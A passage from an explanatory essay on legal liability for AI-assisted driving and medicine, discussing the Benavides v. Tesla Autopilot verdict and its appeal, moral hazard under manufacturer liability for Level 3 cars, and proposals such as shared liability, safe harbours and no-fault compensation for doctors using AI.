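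Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash because he had pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road, and because no change to Autopilot could have stopped him from reaching for his phone. The judge let the case go to trial because an injury can have several legal causes, and a driver who admits responsibility isn't necessarily the only one responsible. At that stage, she had to read disputed evidence in the victims' favour.

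The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Reuters (2025) reports that it set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages to punish the company. Because McGee had settled with the victims separately, he was not a defendant and does not have to pay his share of the award, about $86 million. The jury put most of the blame on the user, but any money paid under the verdict has to come from the maker.

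If McGee had been the one injured, the same split could have left him with nothing, because in most US states a driver who is 67% at fault cannot collect damages. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. A maker's reason to improve its driver monitoring therefore depends partly on whether crashes harm other people or only its own customers. *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, also from Marquette, reports that the jury in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking, assigned Tesla no blame.

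The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reports. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on the case, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a brief of 9 July in which Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla. The states want the court to overturn the verdict or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce Tesla's total from $243 million to about $170 million.

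*U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) also supports Tesla. It argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that carmakers will leave out new safety features if juries can punish them for not adding more. It warns that a car designed to brake for hazards outside its lane might brake for hazards that aren't there and be hit from behind. That risk is real, but it applies to only one of the three missing features at issue. The other two were a camera to check that the driver was watching and a restriction on where Autopilot would work. The victims' experts testified that Cadillac already had such a restriction.

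The weakest part of the case against Tesla is the claim that Autopilot made McGee less careful. People drop phones in ordinary cars too, and one of the victims' experts conceded that it was speculative to say whether McGee would have used his phone without Autopilot. It would help to compare how often the same drivers look away on similar roads with Autopilot on and off. If there was no difference, blaming the design would be much harder to justify.

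### Should the maker pay at Level 3?

The case for making the manufacturer liable is stronger at Level 3, because the driver may lawfully look away. The manufacturer decides where the system works, how early it alerts the driver to take over and what it does if the driver doesn't respond. It can also learn from every car it has sold, which gives it more experience of the system than any one driver has.

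The main objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. A driver who won't have to pay for a crash might fall asleep, or finish a film before answering a takeover request.

The moral hazard objection is weakest where users are least able to meet their duty, because those users were catching few failures anyway. Suppose a machine fails at rate q and users catch a share e of the failures, so that q(1 − e) get through. In the worst case, users stop checking completely once the maker is liable, and all the failures get through. Making the maker liable still improves safety if the maker then reduces the failure rate to below q(1 − e), which means cutting failures by more than the share users used to catch. The maker has to cut failures by more than half if users caught half of them, but by just over 5% if users caught 5%, as in the earlier example of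 a machine that fails once in 1,000 outputs.

A law can also make the manufacturer liable without excusing the user. A legislature can require the manufacturer to compensate the victim in full and still fine a driver who ignores a takeover request, because the fine does not have to reduce the damages. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act does something similar by ending the user's immunity when the takeover period ends. Drivers also have a reason to be careful whatever the law says, because they could be hurt in a crash. Recruiters and doctors face no physical danger from their own mistakes, so removing their liability could reduce their care more than it would reduce drivers' care.

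Together, the liability models described earlier cover both the operator's monitoring and the manufacturer's investment, but the experiments provide less evidence about moral hazard. None of the driving studies varied who would pay for a crash, and the doctors in Liu and Wu's trial faced no real penalty, whatever they were told about responsibility. Dharanikota and Ilango's planned experiments, which vary who bears the blame, should provide a more direct test.

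For Level 3 cars, the best test would compare drivers of the same model under different liability rules. The objection would be right if drivers whose manufacturer accepted liability missed more takeover requests and had more crashes, but not if they responded just as quickly or if the manufacturer's improvements made up for their slower responses.

### Proposals for medicine

Doctors rarely choose the AI systems they work with or decide how many scans they must read in an hour. Some proposals would therefore make hospitals and vendors share liability with doctors. Suppose a vendor advertises that its software misses 5% of brain bleeds, but the hospital's own audit finds that it misses 12%. The vendor could be liable for the misleading figure, the hospital for using the software after the audit, and the radiologist for overlooking a plainly visible bleed.

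Dividing liability among doctors, hospitals and vendors would hold each responsible for what they could have prevented, but a patient might have to sue all three while they blame one another. The division would be hard to defend if it made lawsuits longer without leading hospitals to reduce workloads or vendors to correct their figures. The trial in which doctors shared responsibility with an AI system is only weak evidence against dividing liability this way, because software cannot pay damages or change a rota.

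A safe harbour would protect doctors from negligence claims if they followed specified steps. For example, a radiologist might have to read the scan and record an opinion before looking at the AI's result, then give a reason for any change to that opinion. This would replace the vague standard of care with a duty that doctors could know in advance.

The effect of a safe harbour depends on which decisions it protects. If it protects only doctors who follow the AI, they are not liable for following bad advice. In the earlier model of overriding, the threshold then rises to 100%, so a doctor who cared only about liability would never override. If the safe harbour protects any decision reached through the required steps, doctors are not liable for following bad advice or for overriding good advice, so liability no longer favours either choice.

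Even a balanced safe harbour could encourage doctors to complete the required steps without thinking. A hospital could test for this by planting wrong AI recommendations. If protected doctors accepted more of them than unprotected doctors did, the protection would be doing patients more harm than good.

No-fault compensation would go further by paying injured patients without requiring them to prove negligence. New Zealand already does this for injuries caused by medical treatment. The findings from the mock jurors give this approach some support. Jurors were less likely to find a radiologist at fault for missing a bleed after two readings than after one, whereas a no-fault fund would pay for the same injury in both cases.

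Patients would still have to show that the treatment, and not the illness, had harmed them. A fund financed by general taxation would give hospitals and vendors no financial reason to prevent mistakes. The fund could instead charge them according to the injuries their systems cause, and a professional regulator could discipline careless doctors. If preventable injuries rose in hospitals that joined such a scheme but not in similar hospitals that stayed out, that would suggest fear of lawsuits had been protecting patients.
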